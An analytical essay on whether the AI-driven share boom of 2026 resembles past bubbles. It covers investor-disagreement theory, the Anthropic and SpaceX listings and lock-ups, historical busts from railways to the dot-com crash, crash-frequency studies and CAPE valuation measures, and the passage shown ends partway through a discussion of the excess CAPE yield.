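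Suppose that optimists value a share at €120 and doubters at €80, and that each group will buy a million shares for every euro by which its valuation exceeds the price. If the float is 10 million shares, the optimists buy all of them at €110 and the doubters buy none. If insiders then sell another 30 million, the price must fall to €80 for the optimists to hold all 40 million. With free short selling, the price would have been €95 before the insiders' sale and €80 after it. Half of the €30 fall therefore comes from the end of the overpricing, and the other half from the ordinary discount investors want for holding more of a risky asset.

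Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, modelled this effect with investors who can also resell their shares. In their model, overpricing, trading and volatility all decrease as the float grows. The price also drops on the day a lock-up ends, although everyone has known the date for months, because investors have to guess how much insiders will sell.

The theory depends heavily on the limits to short selling. *Shorting in Speculative Markets* explains that, in models of this kind, the chance to resell is certain to raise the price only when investors cannot sell short and the cost per share of holding a position stays constant as the position grows. If that cost rises steadily with the size of the position, speculation can lower the price instead.

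### Evidence from the dot-com years

Internet shares made up about 6% of the value of the US stock market in early 2000 but about 20% of its trading. The model predicts this pattern, but Pástor and Veronesi's rational theory doesn't explain it, because their economy has a single representative investor, who has nobody to trade with.

Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, looked for the other ingredients. They found that short sellers had borrowed an unusually large proportion of internet companies' shares and were paying more than usual to do so, which suggests that there were too few shares to borrow for everyone who wanted to bet against these companies. They also used the end of lock-ups as a natural experiment, since it suddenly allowed a group of possibly less optimistic owners to sell. Over the following months, internet shares did worse than comparable investments by as much as 33%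 on average. They link the bursting of the bubble to the unprecedented number of lock-ups that ended around that time and to selling by insiders.

The evidence about individual companies is strong. A lock-up's end date is public, so in a market of rational investors its expiry should not bring large, predictable losses. The explanation of the crash is weaker, because companies with no lock-up ending between 10 March and 17 April 2000 also fell in those weeks, when an equally weighted portfolio of internet shares lost more than 58%. New supply of one company's shares might have drawn buyers away from the others, but that effect is hard to separate from a general loss of confidence.

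Other researchers have questioned whether newly listed shares are as hard to sell short as the theory assumes. *Short Selling in Initial Public Offerings* reports short selling on the first day of trading in nearly all the mid-2000s listings it studied. However, short selling can be common and still be too expensive or risky for investors to do enough of it to bring a price down.

Many professional investors pushed prices further up instead of correcting them. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, used the quarterly reports that large US investors must file on their shareholdings. They found that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the boom and reduced their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, so they caught most of the rise and avoided much of the decline. The filings don't show short positions, so some funds may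 have been more cautious than they looked. Even so, the funds' timing suggests that they knew prices were too high and expected them to go higher.

Investors had good reason not to bet against the boom too early. Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds, stayed out of technology shares and lost clients as a result. It announced that it was closing at the end of March 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq peaked. Other professionals sold in large numbers that month while private investors stepped up their buying, so a good part of the loss fell on households. The ECB economists fear that losses could fall on euro area savers in a similar way, though most of these savers have not picked the shares themselves.

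### The listings of 2026

By this theory, a wave of new shares is a sign of overpricing, since owners like to sell when prices are high, and it may also end the overpricing. Companies sold a very large amount of new shares in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, raised $75 billion in June. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion the same month by selling new shares, according to Fortune (2026).

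Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, then broke SpaceX's record when its shares started trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the size of the sale at $81.3 billion. The banks managing the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

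One of the three special features in the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* is Scommegna (2026), *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing*. According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the Review warns that large listings could signal "late-cycle exuberance". Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics made a similar point in June, Fortune reports. He noted that share sales in the United States had surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market, usually defined as a fall of 20% or more, followed each time.

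Three episodes are a small sample, and rational investors could produce the same pattern. Pástor and Veronesi's earlier paper, *Rational IPO Waves* (2005), argues that companies list when investors are content with low returns or expect high profits. Low market returns follow a wave of listings in that model too. The wave is therefore decent evidence that future returns will be modest, but it doesn't do much to show that investors are making a mistake.

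Anthropic's first day was also calm by the standards of the dot-com boom. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US indices hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). According to records kept by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, the average first-day gain was about 70% in 1999 and has been a little under 20% over the past few decades. Anthropic's gain was therefore ordinary, even though it is a famous company that listed in the middle of an AI boom. The modest gain might mean only that the offer price was already high, since a first-day gain compares two share prices and doesn't compare either with profits.

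The small float fits the theory better. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026), so investors in the offering bought only 6 or 7% of the company. SpaceX sold even less, under 5% of a target valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to the investment adviser Cambridge Associates. Hong and colleagues say that in the dot-com years insiders typically had about 80% of a newly listed internet company's shares locked up, which left about 20% to trade. A small group of enthusiasts can therefore have more influence over the share prices of these two companies than over that of a typical internet company in 1999.

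Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of its offering for private investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Ofek and Richardson treated a high proportion of private investors as a sign of more varied opinions, and so of more potential for overpricing.

Index funds, however, buy at any price. Cambridge Associates reported that index providers had waived, or were likely to waive, some of their entry requirements so that the newly listed giants could join quickly. Most large indices count only shares that are free to trade, so the funds buy little at first. ABN AMRO's *The mega IPOs of 2026* puts SpaceX's initial weight in the MSCI World, an index of shares in rich countries, at less than 0.1%, and says it could approach 2% once the lock-up ends. At those weights, a saver with €10,000 in a fund that follows the index would go from owning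 less than €10 of SpaceX to nearly €200, and the fund would have to sell some of its other shares to pay for it.

This forced buying could support the price just as insiders start to sell, which would soften the fall that the theory predicts. It would also pass shares from insiders to savers who never chose to buy them. The ECB pointed out in 2024 that euro area investors' large holdings of US shares make them more exposed to the effects of passive investing. However, index funds lend out many of their shares, which makes short selling easier.

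### Is 1% of the market too little to matter?

Some banks think the market can absorb the new shares without trouble. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* estimates that US listings would raise between $200 billion and $350 billion in 2026, and that companies already listed could sell more than $400 billion of new shares. Both would be records in dollars, but together they equal only about 1% of the roughly $70 trillion US stock market. Barclays says the market is more liquid than in earlier cycles and has more varied sources of money, although it thinks share buybacks may offset less of the new supply than they used to.

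In his November warning about listings, Vujčić compared them with US GDP instead. Share prices have risen much faster than the economy, so the same listings can be large relative to GDP and small relative to the stock market. The comparison with market value is less convincing here, because the dispute is about whether share prices are too high.

The 1% also leaves out the shares that insiders already own but cannot yet sell. At the valuations above, those are worth about $3 trillion for SpaceX and Anthropic together, or more than 4% of the market. Far less than that will reach the market, because founders and long-term backers will keep much of it. The theory is about the supply of the particular shares that investors disagree about, and that supply could increase by a very large amount even though UBS is probably right that investors can find the money for the new shares.

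### Borrowed money and fund managers' opinions

Loans help optimists set the price, because a buyer who borrows half the money can hold twice as many shares. Loans also make a fall worse, since brokers demand more cash when the shares drop far enough, and borrowers who have none must sell.

Investors' margin debt, which is borrowing against the shares in their accounts, passed $1 trillion for the first time in June 2025 and reached nearly $1.2 trillion that October, according to FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. Records in margin debt are not very informative by themselves, because the loans tend to grow along with the value of the shares that secure them. The October total was about four times that of March 2000, but the value of the US stock market had also roughly quadrupled, so borrowing was about as high relative to the market as at the dot-com peak. That is a reason to expect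 forced selling in a downturn, but it is weak evidence on whether prices are too high.

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers gives more direct evidence of what investors believe. In October 2025, 54% of respondents said that AI shares were in a bubble, and 38% said they were not. The same managers held only 3.8% of their portfolios in cash, which is low for the survey. Staying almost fully invested despite seeing a bubble is how hedge funds behaved in 1999 and how buyers behave in Scheinkman and Xiong's model. There are also more ordinary explanations. A manager whose clients compare results with an index takes a professional risk by leaving out its largest companies, and cash is only a rough guide to how much AI stock a manager owns.

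The split in the survey matters more than the majority view. If nearly everyone had agreed that AI shares were overpriced, it would be hard to say who was buying them. When professionals are almost evenly divided, the chance to resell the shares could be worth a lot.

### How to tell the two theories apart

High prices, large swings and a later fall are consistent with both theories. Uncertainty about profits also has a similar effect in both, because it raises prices in the rational theory and gives investors more to disagree about in the other. The theories differ mainly in what they predict about trading, short selling and the end of lock-ups.

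| Evidence | Rational investors, rising risk premium | Disagreement and costly short selling |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | No prediction | Heaviest in the most overpriced shares |
| Cost of borrowing shares to sell short | Does not matter | High for the most overpriced shares |
| End of a lock-up on a known date | Little or no fall | A fall, larger if insiders own more |
| Tendency of the shares to move with the market | Rises before general adoption | No prediction |
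| Later returns on the most disputed shares | A fair reward for their risk | Too low for their risk |

Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2002) tested the last of these predictions on US shares in general. They found that shares in companies whose future profits analysts disagreed about most later earned lower returns than shares in similar companies, which supports the theory of disagreement. However, the effect was strongest among small companies, and the AI boom mostly involves very large ones.

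The main weakness of this theory as an account of the AI boom is that the largest companies' shares are easy to bet against. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and the rest of the Magnificent Seven are plentiful and cheap to borrow, and investors can also use options. Doubters may still hold back for fear of being too early, but the obstacle in the model, the difficulty of betting against shares, is small. The theory is more plausible for SpaceX, Anthropic and other recent listings with few shares to trade. But euro area savers mostly own other companies, so the August post relies on the theory for the shares to which it applies least convincingly.

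Nobody appears to have tested the model on AI shares. The studies that have looked for AI's effect on share prices measure returns, profits and links with the wider market, which do not show whether buyers expect to sell to somebody more optimistic. In January, The Irish Times (2026) argued that "boom" suited the enthusiasm for AI better than "bubble" because irrationality was still hard to diagnose. That is a fair reading of the evidence, although mild overconfidence of the kind in Scheinkman and Xiong's model would be hard to detect even if it were present.

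The new listings will provide a test. Lock-ups commonly last 180 days, according to Portfolio Adviser's *2026 AI mega-IPOs*, so SpaceX's would end in December 2026 and Anthropic's, if it follows the custom, in May 2027. SpaceX is releasing its shares in stages, so any effect on them will be spread out and harder to measure. If both companies' shares fall well behind other technology shares as insiders become free to sell, and if short sellers have been paying heavily to borrow them, the rational theory cannot easily explain that, and it will be evidence for disagreement.

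## The historical record: railways, electricity, radio and the internet

The historical pattern that Andersson and colleagues describe does not depend on either theory. If new technologies regularly bring a steep rise in share prices and then a steep fall, investors have some reason to expect another fall, whatever the cause. Share prices rose and fell with each technology the economists name, but the economists do not discuss booms that ended without a bust, which matter just as much for a forecast.

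### The famous busts

| Shares | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | More than doubled, 1843 to 1845 | 66%, August 1845 to April 1850 |
| US utilities | Six-fold, 1923 to 1929 | At least 53% by July 1931 |
| Radio Corporation of America (RCA) | 13-fold, January 1926 to September 1929 | 97% by 1932 |
| Nasdaq index | Five-fold, August 1995 to March 2000 | 77% by September 2002 |

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was a boom in construction as well as shares. Parliament authorised 90 miles of new line in 1843 and 2,816 miles in 1845 (Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller, 2024, *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices*). Quinn and Turner (2020, *Democratising Speculation*) attribute the boom to low interest rates, a new Railway Act and shares that buyers could pay for in instalments. Hostile newspaper editorials and a rise in interest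 rates helped end it.

Railway shares collapsed slowly. The index in Campbell and Turner (2012), *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, peaked at 1,984 in August 1845 and lost 18% by the end of November. It then fell for more than four years, to 673. An investor who bought at the end of November and held until then lost nearly 60%.

The main reason was that the new lines earned far less than investors expected. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that promoters typically promised that a line would cost £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Most lines cost 50 to 100% more and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Each £100 spent on construction therefore produced between £2.50 and £5 of yearly revenue instead of £10, before running costs. Britain's railway network tripled in length between 1844 and 1851, but most shareholders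 lost heavily, and in 1855 The Economist still called the railways "great failures" commercially. Quinn and Turner conclude that the mania was too wasteful to be a useful way of building a network.

Historians disagree about whether the investors were foolish. Campbell and Turner examined the subscription lists of new railway companies and found that clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors of the time, provided only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided about 31%. Campbell, writing alone, found that investors valued railway shares much like other shares, and concluded that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, also found little support for the rational theory, in which the risk premium rises as adoption spreads. Most likely, many experienced people made the same mistake about profits.

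Investors in the British railway mania of the 1840s had a recent success to encourage them. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes an earlier railway boom, in which prices crashed after 1836 and then recovered as the lines opened. The episode fits the pattern of boom and bust, but investors who held on did well. An investor who had paid £10 towards a London and South Western Railway share by June 1835 had a holding worth £5.50. By the end of 1843, after paying every further instalment and taking up new shares, that investor had spent £95.50 on a holding worth £172.

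In the United States in the 1920s, utility shares rose sixfold in six years while industrial shares rose fourfold, according to Investment Office's *The Bank Bubble of 1929*. Harold Bierman of Cornell University argues that heavy borrowing left the utilities vulnerable to bad news about regulation, and that news came in October 1929. The economist Irving Fisher (1930), in *The Stock Market Crash*, points to Massachusetts regulators' refusal to let Boston's Edison Company split its shares. Utility shares dropped, investors who had borrowed to buy them had to sell, and the panic spread to other shares.

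Fisher still thought that profits had justified most of the rise, and noted that utilities' earnings over nine months of 1929 were 17% higher than a year before. He was not a neutral judge, because he had publicly defended share prices just before the crash. But the figure suggests that a bust can begin while profits are growing quickly.

Shares in RCA, the leading radio company, rose from $43 to $568 and then fell to $15, as Goldfarb and Kirsch recount in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Even with dividends included, people who bought at the peak did not get their money back until the 1960s, by which time RCA earned most of its money from television. Investors in the 1920s recognised important inventions but still paid too much for them. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) cites research by the economic historian Tom Nicholas, who found that the shares of companies with valuable patents rose more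 than others.

The Nasdaq was at 1,005 when the browser company Netscape listed its shares in August 1995. It reached 5,132 in March 2000, then fell to 1,185 by September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion in market value. Collapsing profits and insider selling both seem to have contributed. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

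An investor in the whole index at least kept a stake in the companies that survived. The online shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in early 2000, more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, although its revenue for all of 1999 was about equal to one day of sales at the chain. eToys closed in March 2001. The newspaper Ara (2026) recalled in an editorial about the August post that shares in the Spanish internet company Terra climbed from about €11 to more than €150 and then lost over 95%.

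Society may gain even when shareholders do not. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, suggests that manias fund innovation that would otherwise get too little money, because inventors receive only a small part of the benefit from their work. On this view, it is quite normal for a technology to succeed while its investors are disappointed, as in the August post.

### How often a boom ends in a crash

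Famous busts are a poor guide to the odds that a boom will end badly, because few people write histories of booms that never burst. A better way to estimate the odds is to define a boom in advance, find every case and count how many ended badly. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) did this for US industries from 1928 to 2012. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel prize-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance.

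The study defined a boom as an industry's shares returning at least 100% in two years and beating the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, it also required a return of at least 50% over five years. It defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years. Of the 40 booms, 21 ended in a crash, while the usual chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14%.

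They repeated the exercise with other thresholds, and with industries in other countries from 1987 to 2012:

| Two-year return, and lead over the market | US booms | Share that crashed | Booms elsewhere | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

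The usual chance of a crash outside the United States was 24%. A 50% boom there raised the risk by half, and a 150% boom nearly tripled it.

This is the best historical support for the August post, but it does not mean that selling after a boom is profitable. In the two years after the 40 US booms, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was about zero, roughly the same as the market's. The industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they did. Software shares, for example, met the definition of a boom in March 1999 and gained a further 59% over the next 11 months. By March 2001, they were 36% below their March 1999 level.

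Software shares had also boomed in 1978 and 1992, and neither boom led to a crash within two years. They rose another 128% after the first. Aircraft makers had four booms between 1939 and 1976 without a crash. The industries that did crash include tobacco, restaurants, coal and steel, so the results apply to steep rises in general, not technological revolutions in particular.

The 40 cases also give only a rough estimate of the crash rate. Even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37 and 68%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the 21 crashes come from only about eight periods. Four of the industries boomed in 1928 and 1929, and five in 1999 and 2000. The results from other countries help a little, though many of those booms were part of the same worldwide episodes.

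Studies of whole stock markets give much lower figures. Goetzmann gathered yearly data on about 40 national markets, mostly from 1900 to 2014, including several that wars and revolutions had closed. He found 72 cases in which a market doubled within a year. In only three of them, the market halved the next year, and in 15% it stood at less than half its boom level five years later. Among 460 cases in which a market doubled over three years, 10% were below half their boom level five years later, compared with about 6% for markets in general. Markets that had doubled were more likely to double again than to halve.

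Part of the difference is that Goetzmann compares the market's level at the start and end of the five years, so a market that halves and then partly recovers may not count as a crash. Greenwood and colleagues count any 40% fall along the way. Whole markets also swing less than single industries, because losses in one industry can coincide with gains in another.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, examined 232 years of monthly prices for large US companies. They found 394 months in which the market had risen at least 50% over the previous three years. Within five years, the market rose another 50% after 144 of those months and lost all of the earlier gain after 50. They conclude that a boom is more likely to be followed by another boom than by a full reversal, at every threshold they tested.

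Their counts do not support that for the largest booms. Gains of 75% were followed by 30 further booms and 29 reversals, and doublings by seven further doublings and ten reversals. These numbers are also too small to show that large booms usually reverse, especially since one event, such as the 1929 crash, appears in many overlapping months. The authors warn against calculating precise odds from so few episodes.

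They also repeated the work on industries, using data for 1871 to 1938 and for 1926 to 2024. On average, booming industries again went on to perform much like the market. Both large losses and large further gains became more common after a boom, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found that only crashes did.

None of these studies counts falls of 10%, the usual definition of a correction. The US market has had one about every two years since the Second World War, with or without a new technology, so the history of railways and radio adds little to the five economists' case if they mean a fall of that size. The history is relevant if they mean a fall like that of 2000 to 2002, but it suggests that such a fall is a serious possibility, not the most likely outcome for the market as a whole.

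### Where AI shares fit

Nvidia's 20-fold rise since 2022 would exceed every threshold in the table above, but Nvidia is one company, and its rise took about four years. Greenwood and colleagues studied industries with at least ten companies. In the booming ones, an average of 61% of companies had doubled in price.

The broad US market has risen much less. The S&P 500 stood at roughly 8,100 in mid-September 2026, up about 45% in two years and just over 80% in three. The three-year gain puts it in the group where Goetzmann and colleagues found almost equal numbers of further booms and full reversals, although they used a different index.

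A group of AI shares would have needed to return about 150% in the same two years to beat that market by 100 percentage points. The Magnificent Seven almost certainly did not, because they made up about 30% of the index in 2024 and a gain of that size would have accounted for the market's entire rise. They may have doubled, which would put them near the 50% threshold, where the US crash rate was 20%. Chipmakers on their own may well have passed the 100% threshold, most likely in 2023 or 2024, when Nvidia was rising fastest.

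Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, prices had accelerated, newer companies had risen most and many companies had issued shares. Heavy trading did not distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not, which is some evidence against the theory of disagreement. In the US data, booms with fast sales growth were no less likely to crash.

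The researchers measured the proportion of companies in an industry that had listed or had increased their number of shares by at least 5% in a year. In the software industry, that proportion was 48% in March 1999. The record share sales of 2026 are not the same warning sign, because they came from a few very large sales and the measure counts companies, not money raised. Alphabet's sale would not count at all, because it added less than 5% to the company's shares.

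### Technologies that had no bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch started from inventions instead of share prices, examining 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They read the newspapers of the time and built share price indices where none existed. They call a rise and fall in share prices a bubble only if many inexperienced investors were buying and a persuasive story about the technology was circulating. By this test, radio had a bubble. Insulin, which transformed the treatment of diabetes, attracted no speculation, and neither polyester nor the laser had a boom and bust.

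Telephone shares are a borderline case. The price of American Bell roughly doubled to $296 between October 1881 and March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and then recovered to more than $200. The fall was much less severe than the one that followed the radio boom.

Goldfarb and Kirsch found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology or how
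- investors can buy shares in companies that depend almost entirely on it
- the technology lends itself to a simple and exciting story
- many inexperienced investors have access to the market

Electric lighting shows how much the last condition can matter. The inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879, and the city's business elite financed his company privately. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies using the same system, and traders had two weeks to pay for them. A bubble formed there and burst in the spring of 1882. Because the technology was the same in both cities, its promise alone cannot explain why the bubble formed in London.

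AI easily meets the first and third conditions. Until 2026 it only partly met the second, because most leading AI developers were privately owned or belonged to large companies with other profitable businesses. Anthropic's listing gave the public, including many private investors, a much purer investment in the technology. By this account, the risk of a bubble increased during 2026. But Goldfarb and Kirsch say the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, and they found technologies that met them without a bubble.

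### Why some busts did more damage

A large fall in share prices does not always cause a deep recession. The S&P 500 lost about 49% between 2000 and 2002, but US output barely fell in the recession of 2001, and unemployment peaked at a little over 6%. The index lost about 57% between 2007 and 2009, and in that recession output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%. After the crash of 1929, output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment rose to about 25%.

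Debt explains much of the difference. When a company financed by shares fails, most of the loss falls on its shareholders. When a borrower fails, the lender loses too, and may then have to cut lending to others or sell assets. The housing bust that began in 2007 hit banks and other lenders that had little capital to absorb losses. Most dot-com companies had raised money by selling shares, although some telecoms companies had borrowed heavily and defaulted.

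The utilities of the 1920s added debt in layers. Suppose an electricity company worth $100 million has $50 million of debt, so its shares are worth $50 million. A holding company buys all of them with $25 million of borrowed money and $25 million from its own shareholders. If the electricity company's value drops by 20%, to $80 million, its shares are worth $30 million. The holding company still owes $25 million, so its own shares are worth $5 million, and its shareholders have lost 80%. Anyone who bought the holding company's shares with borrowed money would probably owe more than the shares were worth.

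Samuel Insull's Chicago-based network of electricity companies and railways relied on financing of this kind and collapsed in 1932. *Insull Utilities Trusts collapse* (Flesher, 2022) links the failure to the US laws of 1933 and 1935 that strengthened investor protection and regulated who could own utilities.

The instalment shares of the 1840s also worked rather like debt. A buyer could pay £5 for a £50 share but remained liable for the other £45, which the company could demand even after the share price had collapsed. Debt and similar obligations make a disappointment more damaging, but they do not cause it. The boom of the 1830s also used instalments, and about a quarter of its money came from loans, yet it ended well for most shareholders because the finished lines were profitable.

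It is hard to tell from three recessions how much of the damage debt caused, because the policy response also differed. The US central bank cut interest rates quickly in 2001, but in the early 1930s it allowed thousands of banks to fail. Even so, the amount of borrowing is a better guide to the likely harm than how far share prices fall. AI companies' debt has grown recently, so the mild recession of 2001 is a less reassuring precedent than it was a year ago.

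## Price measures: how expensive US shares are and what that predicts

The studies of past booms looked at how far share prices had risen. A steep rise is less worrying if profits have risen just as fast, so Andersson and colleagues begin their case by comparing US share prices with profits. By the measure they use, the CAPE ratio, US shares have been more expensive only around the peak of the dot-com boom.

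### How the CAPE ratio works

An ordinary price-earnings ratio can be badly misleading because it uses only one year's profits. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, US profits fell so much faster than share prices that the ratio rose above 100 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Shares looked extremely expensive when, in hindsight, it was one of the best times in decades to buy them. In a boom, unusually high profits make shares look cheaper than they are.

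The investors Benjamin Graham and David Dodd suggested averaging profits over five, seven or ten years instead. Robert Shiller, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, chose ten years, long enough to include good and bad times, and adjusted each year's profits for inflation. Suppose a company earned $4 a share in each of five years and $6 in each of the next five, all in today's money. The average is $5, so at a price of $200 the CAPE ratio is 40. The ordinary ratio, which uses only the latest year's $6, is about 33.

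Shiller's monthly US data begin in 1871, so the CAPE ratio, which uses ten years of earnings, starts in 1881. It has averaged 17.8 since then. It was about 33 just before the 1929 crash and reached a record 44.2 in December 1999. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, puts it at 40.3 in early September 2026. Estimates differ by a point or two, partly because the latest profits are not yet known. Advisor Perspectives gives 39.5 for June 2026, while the daily tracker *Shiller PE Ratio* (2026) showed 41.4 on 12 June.

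The S&P 500 closed at 7,401 on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). That is roughly 9% below its mid-September level and probably puts the CAPE ratio between 37 and 39.

The August post charts a ratio for the euro area but gives no number. Siblis Research's *CAPE ratio by country* (2026) has October figures for the euro area's largest markets: 23.2 for Germany, 19.3 for France, 19.5 for Italy, 23.3 for Spain and 24.3 for the Netherlands. The US figure in the same data is 35.1, so American shares cost about 45 to 80% more relative to past profits.

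If the US ratio fell from 40 to 30 and average profits stayed the same, share prices would drop by 25%. A return to 17, slightly below the ratio's long-run average, would mean a fall of 57.5%. Prices would fall less if the ten-year average of profits rose as new profits replaced old ones.

| CAPE ratio falls from 40 to | Price change if average profits are unchanged | Price change if average profits rise by 25% |
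|---|---|---|
| 30 | −25% | −6% |
| 25 | −37.5% | −22% |
| 17 | −57.5% | −47% |

### What the ratio has predicted

Using US data from 1871 to 2000, Shiller and the Harvard economist John Campbell tested whether a high ratio means that investors correctly expect profits to grow quickly. They found that the ratio was poor at forecasting profit growth but helped to forecast share prices. High ratios had usually come down because share prices did badly rather than because profits caught up.

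The relationship is loose and takes years to appear. Economists at the fund manager Vanguard calculated in 2012 that price-earnings ratios, including CAPE, explained about 40% of the variation in US shares' ten-year returns after inflation, and almost none of the variation in one-year returns. Leger likewise finds that valuations have limited power over one to five years. Even over ten years, similar ratios have led to very different results:

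| Starting date | CAPE ratio | Average yearly return over the next ten years, with dividends |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | About 28 | 8.4% |
| December 1999 | 44 | −0.9% |
| December 2014 | About 27 | 13.1% |

Campbell and Shiller presented their work to the US central bank on 3 December 1996. Two days later its chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500 was then at 744. It doubled to 1,527 by March 2000, and at the bottom of the dot-com bust in October 2002 it was still at 777. Someone who sold after the speech could have bought back at a lower price during brief dips in the first few months, but then not again until early 2009.

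More recently, the ratio reached about 40 in November 2021, according to Fortune (2024). The S&P 500 lost a quarter of its value between January and October 2022, but by September 2024 it was 21% above its November 2021 level. Fortune also reports that since the early 1990s, US shares have been cheaper than their long-run average for only a few months, after the 2008 crash. The average therefore mostly reflects an earlier era, and forecasting a return to 17 would be much bolder than forecasting a return to 30.

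Forecasts based on the ratio are nonetheless low. Leger's model gives an average return of 1.3% a year over the next 16 years, before inflation. *Shiller Quarterly Market Forecast 1Q2026* (2026) also gives 1.3% a year for US shares, over ten years, and 7.8% for European shares. At 1.3% a year, $100 grows to $114 in a decade, compared with $164 at the 5.08% that ten-year US government bonds paid in early December, if the interest earns the same rate.

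These forecasts are less certain than their decimal places imply, because the data since 1881 contain only 14 separate ten-year periods. Studies that start a new period every month count the same years many times. Dimensional, a fund manager, compares readings only at the end of each decade and advises investors to "tune out bearish predictions based solely on the CAPE". Its statistical point is sound, although it earns its money by keeping people invested. The ratio has stayed near or above 40 for long only once before, so a forecast from that level depends heavily on what happened after 1999.

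The record partly supports the August post. US shares will probably return less over the next ten years than over the last ten. But low returns could come from a crash and a recovery, or from years in which prices barely move while profits catch up, and the CAPE ratio doesn't predict which.

### Is the comparison with the past fair?

Critics of the ratio argue that ten years of past profits understate what companies can earn now. One complaint is that accounting rules since the early 2000s have required US companies to write down acquisitions that lose value, which lowers reported profits and raises the ratio. Siblis Research removes such one-off charges, which is probably one reason its US figure is 35 rather than close to 40. Even with this adjustment, US shares are still far more expensive than European shares measured in the same way. The huge losses of 2008 and 2009 no longer affect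 the ratio, because those years have dropped out of the ten-year average.

The mix of companies has changed too. Siblis Research's *World stock market CAPE ratio* (2026) points out that businesses which need little capital can justify a higher ratio, since they can pay out more of their earnings. Software and internet companies fitted that description well for many years, but they fit it less well now that they are spending so heavily on data centres.

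The objection about profit growth is stronger. In June 2026 the ordinary price-earnings ratio was 25.3 and the CAPE ratio was 39.5, so the latest year's profits were 56% above the ten-year average. The gap has historically been much smaller, with the ordinary ratio averaging 16.2 and the CAPE ratio 17.8. If profits only kept up with inflation for ten years, the ten-year average would rise to match them, and the CAPE ratio would fall to about 25 without any fall in inflation-adjusted share prices. However, the ordinary ratio is also more than 50% above its historical average, so profit growth explains only part of the high CAPE ratio.

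Shares look cheaper still on the forward price-earnings ratio, which divides the price by the profits analysts forecast for the next 12 months. The S&P 500's ratio was 17.7 on 5 November, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Profit estimates had risen 34% during 2026 and share prices only 7%. The strategist Ed Yardeni therefore called the rise in shares an "earnings-led bull market" in *US MARKETS CALL* (2026).

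According to 金融界, when Vujčić said in September that price-earnings ratios were exceptionally high, he was including forward ratios. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The S&P 500 was about a tenth higher when he spoke than in early November, which suggests a forward ratio of around 20, close to its five-year average. His remark may be true of some AI companies, but it does not seem true of the market as a whole.

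The forward ratio's weakness is that it relies on profits that companies have not yet earned. Together with a CAPE ratio in the high 30s, it implies that analysts expect next year's profits to be about twice the ten-year average. Fortune (2021) warned that ratios of this kind can make shares look "artificially cheap" when profits are unsustainably high. Euronews (2025) reports that AI-related companies accounted for about 80% of the S&P 500's profit growth between November 2022 and late 2025. If AI spending slowed, profits and share prices could fall together, and investors would have had no warning from the forward ratio.

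### Shares compared with bonds

Low interest rates were for years the most common defence of expensive shares. When safe bonds pay very little, investors may reasonably accept a low return on shares as well. In 2020, Shiller and two colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, the excess CAPE yield:

excess CAPE yield = 1/CAPE − real bond yield

The first term is average profit as a percentage of the share price, which is 2.5% at a ratio of 40. The real bond yield is the interest on a ten-year US government bond minus inflation. The result is a rough guide to the risk premium on shares.

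GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026) put the excess yield at 1.49% in mid-April, when the CAPE ratio was 38.7. Bond yields have risen since, and the ten-year yield was 5.08% on 2 December. Shiller subtracts average inflation over the previous ten years, which was roughly 3.3%. An investor who expects lower inflation in future will regard bonds as a better deal:

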